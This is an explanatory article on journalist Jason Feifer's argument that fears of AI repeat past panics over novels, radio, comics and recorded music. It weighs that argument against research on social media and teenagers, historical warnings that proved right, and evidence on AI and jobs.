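# Jason Feifer on AI fears as a recurring technology panic

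## Jason Feifer's career, his podcast and his book

Jason Feifer is an American journalist, the editor in chief of the business magazine *Entrepreneur* and the former host of Pessimists Archive, a podcast about past fears of new technology. He argues that alarm over artificial intelligence (AI) repeats earlier alarm over novels, bicycles, radio and recorded music, and that people will adapt to AI as they did to those. On Beyond Unstoppable (2024), Ben Angel's podcast on technology and psychology, he said that pretty much everything people experience, including AI, "is just a repeat of things that happened before".

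Scholars call the pattern Feifer has in mind a technology panic, meaning widespread alarm that a new technology will damage people or society. People use the term for alarm they judge excessive, and whether it fits alarm about AI is disputed. Some of the researchers who built the technology warn of catastrophic risk, that is, mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. That is a different sort of worry from the fear that children spend too much time listening to the radio.

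Feifer made his fullest statements on AI in 2023 and early 2024, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. His views have changed little since. In mid-2026 he told the small-business writer Gene Marks, in Paychex's *Entrepreneur’s Jason Feifer*, that AI is "normal technology" and not "a weird alien force". He was explaining why busy firms are slow to take up new tools, and the two did not discuss extinction or loss of control.

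### From local newspapers to *Entrepreneur*

Feifer graduated in 2002 from Clark University in Massachusetts, where he had run a student magazine. According to Clark University, he went on to report for two local papers, The Gardner News and the Worcester Telegram & Gazette, while sending unsolicited pitches to editors at national publications. He then got a job at Boston magazine. In Clark University's *Jason Feifer ’02 on Clark, writing, and the next Big Idea*, he said he chose jobs for the skills they would teach him, and gave his rule as "Don't think about your destination; think about your skillset." He said he didn't care about Boston, but the magazine would make him a magazine writer.

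Around 2008, as the recession was starting, he moved to New York as a junior editor at Men's Health, his first job in national media. The company soon closed Best Life, a sister magazine for older and richer men, and laid off its staff. Feifer still uses the episode to explain how he thinks about loss. He told Angel that Men's Health had created Best Life because luxury advertisers found Men's Health too down-market. When the economy worsened, those advertisers left and the magazine no longer had a reason to exist. He grants that the closure hurt the people who worked there but doesn't think it left the world worse off, and he reasons about AI and jobs in much the same way.

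He later worked as a senior editor at Fast Company and deputy editor at Maxim. He joined *Entrepreneur* in November 2015, and in October 2016 the magazine promoted him from executive editor to editor in chief to replace Amy Cosper (Roush, 2016, *Entrepreneur magazine names new editor*). His main change was to the magazine's intended audience, which had been owners of small businesses. He told Roush (2019, *Q&A*) that "entrepreneur" had become "a mindset and identity", and he widened the coverage to include the emotional side of working for oneself.

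Feifer's author page on Entrepreneur's site, *Jason Feifer*, still listed him in June 2026 as the magazine's editor in chief. It also listed him as host of the business podcast Problem Solvers and writer of One Thing Better, a newsletter that gives readers one way each week to improve their work. He also gives paid talks on adaptability, and his clients have included Google, Pfizer and Clorox. Readers may want to know that part of his income therefore depends on the message that people can learn to handle change, though this doesn't make the message wrong.

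Feifer knows about businesses and about how people have reacted to new things. He is not a technologist and doesn't claim to be one, and his views on what AI systems can or will be able to do are those of a well-informed reporter. When Marks asked him about the privacy of business data, he answered that other people specialise in the subject, "and that's not me". When Angel asked which new jobs AI would create, he said he couldn't tell the future.

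### Pessimists Archive

The podcast began in 2016. In September of that year, Product Hunt's *The makers behind Pessimists Archive Podcast* (2016) listed an episode on the Walkman, Sony's portable cassette player, and named Louis Anslow as its maker. Accounts of who founded the show differ slightly. Feifer told his old university that he had created it, while The Roots of Progress' *Build for Tomorrow with Jason Feifer*, a post on a blog about the history of progress, calls him "one of the creators". The closing credits of a 2020 episode read "Pessimists Archive is me and Louis Anslow", and joint credit seems fairest. Timber's *The Growth of Pessimists Archive, with Jason Feifer* reports that Feifer wrote, produced and hosted the show, and puts its audience at about 50,000 listeners an episode. Anslow looks after the archive itself, a collection of old press clippings. Neither the podcast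 nor the archive belonged to *Entrepreneur*, which made its own podcasts in-house, and Feifer described Pessimists Archive to Roush as a personal project.

The podcast's subjects included novels, elevators, chain stores and the waltz, according to Reason's *Pessimists Archive Podcaster Jason Feifer Debunks Past Panics*. Episodes tended to start from something in the present. One began with a takeaway cocktail that Feifer bought in Boulder, Colorado, on New Year's Eve. He told Boulder Weekly's *‘Build For Tomorrow’* that he wondered why takeaway cocktails had ever been illegal, so he searched historical documents and consulted experts.

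A September 2020 episode on election interference shows the method in full. Feifer asks listeners to name the year in which a foreign power used the leading medium of the day to sway an American presidential election. They will think of 2016, but he offers 1796, when France's envoy sent letters to a Philadelphia newspaper to help Thomas Jefferson beat John Adams. Jeffrey Pasley, a historian at the University of Missouri, explains what the French wanted. A second guest, David Shimer, had interviewed more than 130 former officials for a book on covert interference in elections. He describes the CIA's propaganda campaign in Italy in 1948 and a racist letter that the KGB forged in the Ku Klux Klan's name and sent to African and Asian delegations at the United Nations in 1960. Between the interviews, actors read clippings about early radio. In 1928 *Popular Science* was hopeful about radio's effect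 on elections, and by 1936 *The New York Times* was reporting on propaganda crossing Europe's borders. The present-day parallel is *The Social Dilemma*, a Netflix documentary whose speakers blame social media for much the same problems.

Feifer also answers the objection that this time is different. In that Pessimists Archive episode, he says that speed is relative: six-week-old news from Europe seemed startlingly fresh to an American of the 1790s, and people a century from now will think today's phones are toys. He gave Angel the same answer about AI, comparing seeing ChatGPT for the first time to hearing a phonograph for the first time. This is a good reply to anyone who argues from how overwhelming a technology feels, but it doesn't address claims about what a technology can do, which is the kind of claim that people worried about catastrophic risk make.

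The election episode is also less dismissive than the show's reputation suggests. Feifer says he isn't trying to diminish the subject, and Shimer's cases describe a real harm that kept coming back. They end by discussing remedies, including security standards for voting systems and joint penalties on Russia. In this episode the long history makes the problem look bigger, which was unusual for the show. Timber describes its cast as naysayers who, in retrospect, "look pretty silly". Because the show usually picks fears that came to nothing, it can't be used to judge how often fears turn out to be unfounded.

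Advertisers helped fund Feifer's podcast, as did at least one institution, the Charles Koch Institute, named after the industrialist and libertarian donor. In the credits of the election episode, Feifer thanks the institute for supporting the show "in part", says it believes that advances in technology have transformed society for the better, and invites listeners to send it proposals. The institute had also given him a speaker's page for one of its events in 2019. According to Build For Tomorrow's *How to Communicate With the Future*, the sponsors of another episode included a privacy service, an online therapy company and *Believe in People*, a book by Koch. The show's optimism suited its backers, but the institute's support, which Feifer disclosed on air, is not evidence that anyone there chose topics or edited scripts.

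Feifer later renamed the podcast Build For Tomorrow. He explained in Build For Tomorrow's *Did Pessimists Archive Change Its Name?* that the show was optimistic and needed a name to match. Some later episodes covered hopes as well as fears. One discussed a 1923 prediction that electricity would cut the working day to four hours by 2023. In *Build For Tomorrow*, Feifer called the prediction "shockingly right… and yet totally wrong". Play Podcasts lists 62 episodes between 2016 and 2023, with a median length of 44 minutes. The last entry in the feed directs listeners to his next show, Help Wanted.

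Anslow continues the archive and a newsletter without Feifer under the older name, Pessimists Archive, which the social media accounts also kept. According to its website, the archive aims to teach people about the history of technophobia, on the theory that people who remember how earlier generations feared now-familiar things will be less afraid of new ones. The site also thanks supporters who share the goal of "encouraging and defending technological progress". What the archive publishes about AI today is therefore Anslow's work, not Feifer's.

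### The book and its four phases

Harmony Books published Feifer's book, also called *Build for Tomorrow*, in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT was released. He had already developed its argument when interviewers began to ask him about AI, and he then applied it to fears of the technology.

The book applies the podcast's history to self-help. An excerpt in Future, a publication of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, describes the work of the psychologist Amy Orben, who found that each generation repeats the same worry about a new technology and learns little from the last time. Feifer advises readers that the next time they love something they expected to hate, they should write down why they resisted it and what happened afterwards, and keep the note for the next change. He admitted to the same resistance in Babson Thought & Action's *Jason Feifer*: "As much as I preach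 embracing change, I fall victim to that negativity."

The book centres on four phases of change, which Decoding AQ (2023), another podcast that interviewed him, lists as panic, adaptation, new normal and "wouldn't go back". In the last phase, a person has gained something so valuable that they would refuse to return to the time before it. Feifer traces the panic to loss aversion, the well-documented tendency to feel a loss more keenly than a gain of the same size. People can see immediately what a change will take from them, but what they will gain is still vague or doesn't exist yet, so they judge the change by what they will lose.

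The hardest case that Feifer likes to tell is the bubonic plague of the 1300s. In March 2020, with Covid spreading, he rang Andrew Rabin, a medieval scholar at the University of Louisville, to ask whether any good had come of it. He told Angel the story without naming the phases, but they fit it closely:

- **Panic.** The plague killed upwards of 60% of Europe, by Feifer's figure, which is at the top of the range that historians give.
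- **Adaptation.** Lords who had lost their serfs had to compete for the survivors, and the survivors found that they could ask for pay or leave for the towns.
- **New normal.** Paid work on agreed terms spread. Feifer credits the plague with creating the employment contract.
- **Wouldn't go back.** Hardly anyone would now trade wages for serfdom.

The real history was rougher than Feifer's sequence. England's rulers passed laws in 1349 and 1351 to hold wages at their old level, and over the following centuries landlords in much of eastern Europe bound their peasants more tightly than before. Who gained from the adaptation depended largely on who held power. Feifer acknowledges the suffering ("It was awful," he says), but the verdict in his fourth phase comes only from the living and leaves out the people the plague killed. That matters little when a change takes away somebody's job or habit,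 but a great deal if the feared outcome is that few people are left to adapt. Some technologies also reached the third phase but never the fourth. Leaded petrol was normal for decades before one country after another took it off the market.

Feifer advises people to define themselves by a purpose that still holds when their tasks change. His own example is "I am not a writer. I am a storyteller." He told Angel that software might take over some of the writing, which would leave someone who sees himself purely as a writer in trouble, while a storyteller could still give talks, make podcasts and advise companies. He added that he was speaking "from a place of privilege", given his job and his industry. That is a fair concession, because an editor who gives talks and has a readership can redescribe his work more easily than someone whose employer pays for a single task. Feifer nevertheless thinks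 people at every level of the economy have a similar purpose to rely on.

All this is advice to individuals. *Jason Feifer on Managing Change in Life and Society*, a favourable review from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, says the book "generally stops short" of applying Feifer's theory to politics and policy, apart from a few examples of foolish old rules such as those on the colour of margarine. The review then applies the theory to policy itself, arguing that automatic opposition to new technologies, including AI, will leave society "poorer, not safer".

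That is a larger step than it looks, because the book addresses people who can't stop a change and have to live with it. For them, the advice to skip the panic and start adapting is mostly sound. But a government, or a company deciding whether to release an AI system, has some say over whether the change happens and in what form. Feifer took the step himself in 2023, when podcast hosts began asking him about AI. In *Jason Feifer*, show notes from that July, Lanos presents him as an optimist who calms fears of AI by recalling past panics over inventions people now embrace. The host, Cal Fussman, was less sure, and wondered whether humanity was taking "baby steps" toward its own end.

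## The argument from past technology panics

Feifer makes his case about AI mostly through stories. Put as steps, the argument is:

1. New technologies keep provoking much the same fears.
2. The fears fade as people adapt.
3. AI is provoking fears of this kind.
4. So the fears about AI will probably fade too.

Feifer bases the steps on his belief that the present is "just a repeat" of the past. When Angel said people felt like guinea pigs in an AI experiment, Feifer answered that the telegraph was also an experiment on live human beings, and that nobody could learn its effects until people used it.

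The first step of the argument is well supported. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, traces such worries back to Greek philosophers who thought writing might damage society. Sidonie Gruenberg, director of the Child Study Association of America, had already noticed the repetition in 1935, when she listed films, cars, telephones and cheap paperbacks among the earlier arrivals that had left parents "unprepared, frightened, resentful, and helpless". Gruenberg still worried about radio, because parents couldn't lock it out of the house.

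The second step needs more care because a fear may fade for reasons other than being false. People may have stopped minding after it came true, somebody may have fixed the problem, or a newer worry may have taken its place.

### Novels, bicycles, radio and comic books

Feifer told Angel that people thought novels would make women infertile. He told Reason that doctors thought novels drained a woman's finite energy, and that "everyone" believed reading them could drive women insane. The historical evidence supports a weaker claim. Orben describes 18th-century worries about reading addiction, which critics blamed for risk-taking and immorality, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Technology in Context* adds that some expected young readers to act out the dangerous parts of books like *Gulliver's Travels*. Some 19th-century doctors did connect fiction with women's reproductive health.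 But the infertility claim most resembles an argument that Edward Clarke, a former Harvard medical professor, made in 1873 about the energy girls spent on study, not on novels. And "everyone" can't have believed that novels drove women insane, given how many women were buying them. The health fears were false, and fiction became respectable enough for schools to teach it.

Feifer says people believed that the spinning wheels of bicycles would make riders, or women in particular, insane, but he doesn't say who believed it. Doctors in the 1890s did warn women about cycling, but their best-known complaint was "bicycle face", a strained expression that they blamed on the effort of balancing. Feifer told Reason he wonders whether critics really believed the medical claims or simply disliked the freedom that bicycles gave women. If they feared that freedom, they were right about the effect. The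 suffragist Susan B. Anthony said in 1896 that the bicycle had done more to emancipate women than anything else in the world. That fear faded because later generations approved of women's new freedom.

The radio scare has a clear source in a 1941 study of hundreds of children aged 6 to 16, in which the American paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in the cinema. According to Orben, Preston compared the addicted children to chronic alcoholics and reported that the heaviest consumers were more nervous and slept and ate worse. Feifer's summary, that people thought radio would create addictions, is fair. Radio had spread quickly by then, and the number of sets Americans owned rose from about 6,000 in 1922 to 44 million in 1940. Parents later stopped worrying about radio, and many would now be delighted to find a child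 listening to a radio play instead of looking at a phone. But the fear that governments would use radio for propaganda, which Feifer covered in his election episode, turned out to be justified.

Comic books are Feifer's strongest case because the response to the panic did damage. In April 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham (Feifer calls him a psychologist) testified to a Senate subcommittee on juvenile delinquency. In a recording that Feifer plays on the podcast, Wertham calls comics "an important contributing factor in many cases of juvenile delinquency". Feifer gave Angel a broader version of this claim, that comics drove children to "murderous states". Later that year, publishers who feared regulation wrote their own Comics Code and set up an authority to enforce it. The code banned vampires and werewolves and required good to triumph over evil. Feifer says it squashed creative work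 in the industry for decades, which is broadly right. Orben notes that adolescent aggression remained a problem anyway.

Wertham's evidence was also bad. Carol Tilley, a library scholar at the University of Illinois, compared his private papers with his published claims. In 2012, 58 years after the hearing, she reported that he had manipulated and in places fabricated his evidence, partly by leaving out other likely causes of the children's troubles. Her findings are a good reason to check evidence before acting on it, but they don't show that alarms in general are false.

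### Orben's Sisyphean cycle

Feifer takes his explanation of the pattern from Orben, whom he interviewed for a 2020 episode called *What Will We Fear Next?* She had spent about three years studying social media and teenagers when she went looking for a historical anecdote and found Preston's article. She told him it felt like "exactly the same conversation" 80 years earlier. She named her four-stage theory after Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to push a boulder uphill for ever.

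In the first, panic creation, a technology changes how children or other supposedly vulnerable people spend their time, and the public connects the change with something it was already worried about. Technological determinism, the belief that technology shapes society while society can do little to shape technology, encourages this. Feifer's example is pinball, which critics tied to juvenile delinquency. He puts the panic in the 1950s, but Fiorello La Guardia, the New York mayor he describes smashing the machines with a sledgehammer, left office in 1945.

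In the next stage, political outsourcing, politicians take up the cause, since a manufacturer is easier to blame than inequality or their own policies, and they turn to scientists for answers. Orben calls the third stage wheel reinvention. Researchers have no general theory of how technologies affect people, so they start by asking whether the whole technology harms all children. Only later do they ask which children, what content, and whether unhappy children simply use it more. In the last stage, no progress and new panic, their evidence arrives too late to guide policy. By then a newer technology has drawn away attention and money, and research starts over.

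That ending weakens Feifer's second step. Orben says that evidence didn't settle the public's concerns about radio, comics, television or video games, and that people moved on to the next thing. If so, the end of a panic is little evidence that the technology was safe. She also draws on the philosopher David Collingridge's point that by the time a technology's bad effects are visible, society has built so much around it that control is slow and expensive. She thinks seriously harmful technologies may not have been invented yet, but that it is "just a matter of time until they are."

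Feifer's book accurately reports Orben's proposed remedy, which is for researchers to start collecting data five or ten years before a panic, while nobody is demanding answers. But the excerpt in Future then turns her theory into advice for anyone facing something new: "All you need to do is say yes." Orben argues for learning about a technology's effects sooner, and what researchers learn may give them reason to say no to it.

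### The study of 355,358 adolescents

Orben also reexamined the data behind the alarm over social media. She and Andrew Przybylski, a psychologist at Oxford, published the results in 2019. They used two American surveys and one British one, covering 355,358 adolescents, mostly aged 12 to 18, between 2007 and 2016. *Improving Transparency*, a chapter of Orben's thesis, describes the method in detail.

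Large surveys leave researchers with many choices, such as which questions measure well-being and whether to adjust for family background. A researcher who tries several combinations and publishes only the most striking result can find almost anything. Orben and Przybylski used specification curve analysis, running all the defensible combinations and reporting the full range of results. They counted 372 combinations for one American survey, 40,966 for the other and about 604 million for the British one, of which they ran 20,004.

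Teenagers who used more technology had slightly lower well-being, but technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation. On a scale where 0 means no association and −1 a perfect negative one, the median results for the three surveys were −0.035, −0.005 and −0.032. In the British data, adjusting for factors such as household income and closeness to parents shrank the median from −0.068 to −0.005. For comparison, Orben ran the same analysis on other parts of teenagers' lives. In one American survey, well-being's association with eating potatoes was 0.86 times as large as its association with technology use, and its association with being bullied was 4.33 times as large. In the British survey, the association with wearing glasses was 1.45 times as large as the one with technology use.

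Feifer jokingly concludes on the podcast that the internet is "just as bad for a young mind as a potato", but the study can't support that. The data are correlational, so they don't show whether technology makes teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers use more of it, and a small average effect can hide serious harm to a few. In *Screens, Teens, and Psychological Well-Being*, Twenge, Blake and colleagues (2020) criticised the statistics in a different paper by Orben and Przybylski, based on time diaries. They objected that linear correlations obscure curved relationships, and pointed out that twice as many heavy users of social media as light users were depressed. The 2019 study also relied on linear regression, so the same objection applies. The two findings are compatible, because technology can explain very little of the variation across all teenagers while the heaviest users do much worse.

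This panic hasn't ended, either. Feifer opened the 2020 episode by asking whether the pandemic had ended the backlash against big technology companies. He relied mainly on Justin E. H. Smith, a philosopher who had been writing a book against social media and found during lockdown that he could hardly remember why he was angry. Smith published the book in 2022, and its subtitle still ended with the words "A Warning". After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media* now sets out seven lines of evidence that the platforms harm adolescents, one of which is the testimony of parents, teachers and clinicians. Feifer's history weakens that line of evidence, since parents and doctors also testified against radio. It is a much weaker objection to experiments or to studies that follow the same teenagers over time.

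In her recent work, Orben treats the question as open and urgent. She led the UK government's *Feasibility Study of Methods and Data to Understand the Impact of Smartphones* (2025), which again found a small, consistent correlation between time on social media and poorer mental health. It also found some evidence that heavier use comes before the decline, but no experiments that cut healthy adolescents' time on social media. The study treats harm to individual children, including sexual exploitation and death, as a separate matter that needs urgent attention whatever the average effect.

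In the same year she and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University argued in the journal *Science* that technology companies leave safety research to underfunded academics and then cite the lack of evidence when governments try to act. According to the University of Cambridge, they compare this with the conduct of the oil and chemical industries. They want public registries where people can report harms, and a standard of "minimum viable evidence" that would let researchers start testing remedies before proving the cause. The standard would drop further if a company obstructed research.

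AI is already going through the cycle. Orben's 2025 review found no reviews on AI chat applications and adolescent mental health. In *From social media to artificial intelligence*, Mansfield, Ghai, Przybylski and colleagues (2025) urge researchers to correct the recurring faults of earlier work before studies of AI accumulate. By October 2026, NPR was reporting in *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) that most children turn to chatbots for homework and when they feel stressed, lonely or anxious, and that their mental health is correlated with how they use them. This raises the same question researchers asked about Facebook, which is whether use affects mental health or mental health affects use.

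### Kevin Roose on the use of criticism

For the second half of the 2020 episode, Feifer asked two guests what would alarm people in five to ten years. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, and Peter Diamandis, the founder of the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs prize competitions for inventors, both named AI first, two years before ChatGPT was released. Roose had spent the morning typing questions to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, and could imagine people misusing such a system during an election or civil unrest. Diamandis was more optimistic and predicted that within five years it would be malpractice for a doctor to diagnose a patient without AI.

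Roose also defended the critics whom the podcast usually laughs at, saying they help everyone anticipate and avoid problems. He said that after years of argument over Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, the people building the next social networks would think about hate speech much earlier than they otherwise would have. He also cited facial recognition, which several cities banned police from using after a dispute over software that identifies strangers from a photograph. Roose considered that "a healthy airing out of potential problems", though some might call it a panic.

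If Roose is right, some technologies turned out well partly because people were afraid of them. Elevators, which Feifer also discusses, are an example. He told Reason that their makers calmed nervous passengers with a recorded voice announcing "Going up, going down." But early passengers had good reason to be nervous, because hoisting ropes broke. In 1854 Elisha Otis stood on a platform in New York, had the rope cut, and showed that his safety brake would hold. People adapted to elevators after engineers had made them safer. If people had followed advice to skip the fear, engineers would have had less reason to develop the brake.

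Feifer doesn't really answer Roose in the episode. He says his opinion in 2020 of a technology in 2030 isn't relevant, because nobody can predict what needs it will meet or what people will expect by then. That caution is reasonable, but it applies equally to a forecast that people will be comfortable with the technology.

### How much alarm reveals about danger

Many past warnings about technology were right, and people should have heeded them. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers. Britain did not completely ban asbestos until 1999. In October 1924 five men died after working with tetraethyl lead, a petrol additive, at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that leaded petrol would slowly poison the public, but a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for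 prohibiting it. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

A collection of such warnings would be as selective as Feifer's. To judge what an alarm is worth, one would need to know how often people raise the alarm over dangerous technologies and how often over harmless ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of new technologies are seriously dangerous, and that alarm greets 95% of the dangerous ones and 90% of the harmless ones. Out of 2,000 technologies, the numbers would be:

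| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 1,710 | 190 | 1,900 |
| Total | 1,805 | 195 | 2,000 |

Of the 1,805 technologies that cause alarm, 95 are dangerous, or about 5.3%. The alarm raises the estimated chance of danger only slightly, from 5% to 5.3%. Feifer is therefore right that public alarm is weak evidence of danger, even though the public in this example almost never misses a real threat.

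But the estimate hasn't fallen. Someone who feels reassured by a familiar sort of alarm about AI has made the opposite mistake, because alarm is evidence of safety only if harmless technologies provoke it more often than dangerous ones. With these figures, learning about the panics over novels and radio should barely change how dangerous anyone thinks AI is. How much a 5% chance matters depends on how bad the harm would be and whether anyone could undo it.

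Some warnings are much stronger evidence of danger than general alarm. Suppose people can point to documented injuries early on for 40% of dangerous technologies and only 5% of harmless ones. Then 40 dangerous technologies and 95 harmless ones would come with such a warning, and the chance of danger would rise from 5% to about 30%. The deaths at the refinery were evidence of this kind, and critics of the novel never had comparable evidence.

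## What Feifer says AI will do to work

Most of what Feifer has said about AI concerns jobs. Beyond saying that people will adapt, he told Angel that when technology automates something people used to do, "it does not create a net loss of jobs", only a shift from some jobs to others. He made the same case in *Change Is Inevitable and So Is AI. Are You Ready?* (2023), an onstage interview for TriNet, which handles payroll and personnel for smaller firms.

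Feifer told TriNet that earlier machines did put people out of work and that he didn't want to dismiss that, and he told Angel there would be "winners and losers". He doesn't try to name the new jobs, because nobody could have predicted the DJ or the audio technician when recorded music began.

That last point is fair. David Autor, an MIT economist whom Feifer has interviewed, found with three colleagues in *New Frontiers* (2024) that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that didn't exist in 1940. But Autor's team also found that automation had reduced demand for labour more strongly over the last four decades than before, while the effect of innovations that create work had not grown.

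### The lump of labour fallacy

Feifer's favourite economic term is the lump of labour fallacy, which the British economist David Schloss named in 1891. It is the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so machines or newcomers must put other people out of work. As an example, Feifer says immigrants take jobs but also create them by buying things. "The same is true with technology," he told Angel.

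It isn't quite the same, because software earns no wages and does no shopping. The money it saves goes to customers as lower prices or to owners as profit, and they spend it on something else. This has usually been enough. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2% do now, and the rest found other work. (Feifer told Angel that early tractors led to professional baseball. Cincinnati had a professional team in 1869, decades before farmers were buying tractors, but his general point about farming is right.)

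Showing that someone has committed the fallacy doesn't prove that the jobs are safe, though. The amount of work in an economy can keep growing while the share that needs a person shrinks. In the early 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses. Americans kept about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, although they were moving far more goods. Unlike horses, people can learn new trades, own shares and vote. But the farm workers found other jobs because factories and offices needed things done that machines couldn't do. If AI could do nearly everything, people might still find work where its advantage was smallest, but that work might not pay enough to live on.

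### The law firm and the billable hour

Soon after ChatGPT came out, Feifer spoke at a law firm's retreat in San Francisco, and almost every question from the lawyers was about AI. The firm's chief executive told him afterwards that AI would make it much quicker to write motions, which are formal requests to a court, and that the firm charged by the hour. The lawyers hadn't wanted to say this aloud. Feifer thought it was fantastic, because clients and lawyers both hate billable hours and no firm had previously had a reason to give them up. AI would "break a thing that was already broken". The executive had already hired an AI expert and was thinking about using the time saved to serve people who couldn't afford the firm. Feifer therefore told TriNet not to expect a lot of laid-off lawyers.

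He gave Angel an example in which the work goes twice as fast and a client who paid $10,000 a month now pays $5,000. To keep its income and its lawyers, the firm has to sell twice as much work. Whether it can depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. If the elasticity is *e*, halving the price multiplies sales by 2^*e*. Since each job takes half the time, the lawyers' total hours change by a factor of 2^(*e* − 1). At an elasticity of 1, the hours stay the same. At 0.5, the firm sells 41% more work but needs 29% fewer hours, and at 1.5 it needs 41% more hours.

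Law is a promising example for Feifer because so many people lack legal help. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help, or not enough, with 92% of their serious civil legal problems. But a family facing eviction probably couldn't afford a lawyer even at half the corporate rate.

The calculation also assumes that a lawyer still does half of the work on each new case. If AI does 90%, the firm needs ten times as many cases to keep everyone busy, and if AI does all of it, no number of new clients will keep the lawyers busy. Feifer told TriNet that people might one day file a motion without hiring a lawyer at all, which he called "amazing". That would be good for those people, but it would not bring the firm new clients.

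Feifer's newsletter is a small example. He told TriNet that he illustrated each edition with DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, and that this put no illustrator out of work because he would never have paid for one. That is true, and AI also met all of the new demand that the cheaper service created.

Feifer's better answer is that customers often want a person. In his July 2026 interview with Paychex, he recalled the founder of Redfin, a company that set out to remove estate agents from house sales. It ended up hiring a lot of them because buyers wanted someone they trusted in the largest transaction of their lives. Some jobs will probably survive for this reason even when software can do them. But customers' preference for a person gives weaker protection to a junior lawyer who drafts motions and never meets the client.

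In the same interview, he repeated the law firm story. Three years after the earlier telling, he still said that "somebody is going to" build a replacement for billable hours.

### Sousa and the phonograph

Feifer's main historical example is John Philip Sousa, the American bandleader and march composer, who attacked recorded music in a 1906 essay, *The Menace of Mechanical Music*. Sousa predicted that amateur playing would decline once a machine could supply the music. Feifer says the number of people learning instruments went "wildly up" instead.

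Feifer enjoys Sousa's odder arguments, and Sousa did make at least one of them. He complained that a dance band has to rest, which gives the dancers a chance to talk, while a machine can play all night. Feifer exaggerates when he says Sousa claimed that nobody would ever meet again.

The figures for the following decades don't show a wild rise. American factories made more than 360,000 pianos in the peak year of 1909 and well under half as many in 1929, while phonographs and then radios spread. In the early 1920s, more than half of new pianos were player pianos, which could play themselves. The census counted about 139,000 musicians and music teachers in 1910, 130,000 in 1920 and 165,000 in 1930, an increase slower than the population's. By their union's count, about 22,000 musicians who had accompanied silent films lost their jobs when sound came to the cinema in the late 1920s, and only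 a few hundred found work recording soundtracks.

Sousa was wrong too. School bands spread in the 1920s, millions of people bought guitars after the Second World War, and the recording industry created jobs he couldn't have imagined. Feifer is right about the long run, but a cinema pianist who was 45 in 1929 didn't have time to wait for new kinds of work to appear.

A change in the law also contributed to the happy ending. One of Sousa's main complaints was that companies selling records and piano rolls paid composers nothing. Congress agreed in 1909 and required the companies to pay composers two cents a copy.

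Feifer's other story about musicians has the same gap. He told TriNet that when James Petrillo's union went on strike in the 1940s, "nobody performed and nobody recorded", which left room for singers and guitarists outside the union and so for rock and roll. He concluded that creative people who withdraw in protest get left behind. But the strike, which ran from 1942 to 1944, was against making records, and the musicians kept playing live. It did help solo singers, but it also ended with the record companies paying into a fund that hired musicians for free public concerts. In September 2023, the month TriNet published the interview, Hollywood's writers ended a strike with a contract that limited how studios could use AI.

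### The knitting machines

Feifer's second piece of evidence comes from a knitting historian he telephoned. Feifer says workers knitted plain socks all day until the machines of the Industrial Revolution replaced them. He says they were then free from repetitive work but had to compete, so they invented the regional styles people now admire, such as Fair Isle jumpers. He connects this with the Luddites, who broke into workshops and smashed machines.

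William Lee invented the stocking frame, a knitting machine, in 1589, about two centuries before the Industrial Revolution was under way. By the time of the Luddite attacks in 1811, the stocking makers of Nottinghamshire had operated frames for generations. They smashed the frames of employers who cut wages, hired untrained workers or used wide frames to make shoddy stockings.

Job counts alone don't show how the stocking knitters fared afterwards. Britain had about 30,000 stocking frames in 1812 and more than 48,000 by 1844, so there was no net loss of work. But too many people competed for it, most of them had to rent their frames, and wages fell so low that in 1845 a government commissioner reported on the poverty of the trade.

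Fair Isle knitting came from the Shetland Islands, north of Scotland, where women had long knitted by hand at home. The history there partly supports Feifer. When machine-made stockings undercut the coarse ones that Shetlanders sold, some knitters turned to fine lace and later to patterned jumpers, which machines couldn't easily copy. The Prince of Wales made the style fashionable by wearing a Fair Isle jumper in the early 1920s. The work was creative but poorly paid. An official inquiry in 1872 heard that Shetland merchants often paid knitters in tea and cloth instead of money. The Aran jumper of western Ireland dates only from around the start of the 20th century, much too late for the Luddites' contemporaries to have created it.

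### Jobs since ChatGPT

So far Feifer's forecast about the total number of jobs has held up well. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, argued in Fortune (2026) that by 2025 it was hard to find cases where language models had taken over many jobs, and that companies blaming AI for layoffs were at best acting in anticipation of its effects. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI, rejects the idea of mass unemployment much more strongly, according to Lichtenberg's *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’* (2026). Some heads of AI companies have also softened their warnings. The writer Cal Newport reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI said he was "delighted" to have been wrong about a jobs apocalypse. Dario Amodei of Anthropic now expects AI to replace large parts of jobs instead of whole ones.

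The evidence is less reassuring for people starting out. In an August 2026 paper whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, the Stanford researchers Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen nevertheless found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In October the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. However, a Statistics Canada study, which Head Topics reported in November, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else was at least partly responsible.

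If the Stanford and French results do reflect the effects of AI, they show a loss that Feifer's stories leave out. His displaced knitters and musicians already had a skill they could use in a new way, but someone who can't get a first job doesn't have one yet. Feifer learned his own trade in junior jobs at local newspapers, writing the kind of routine copy that software now produces easily.

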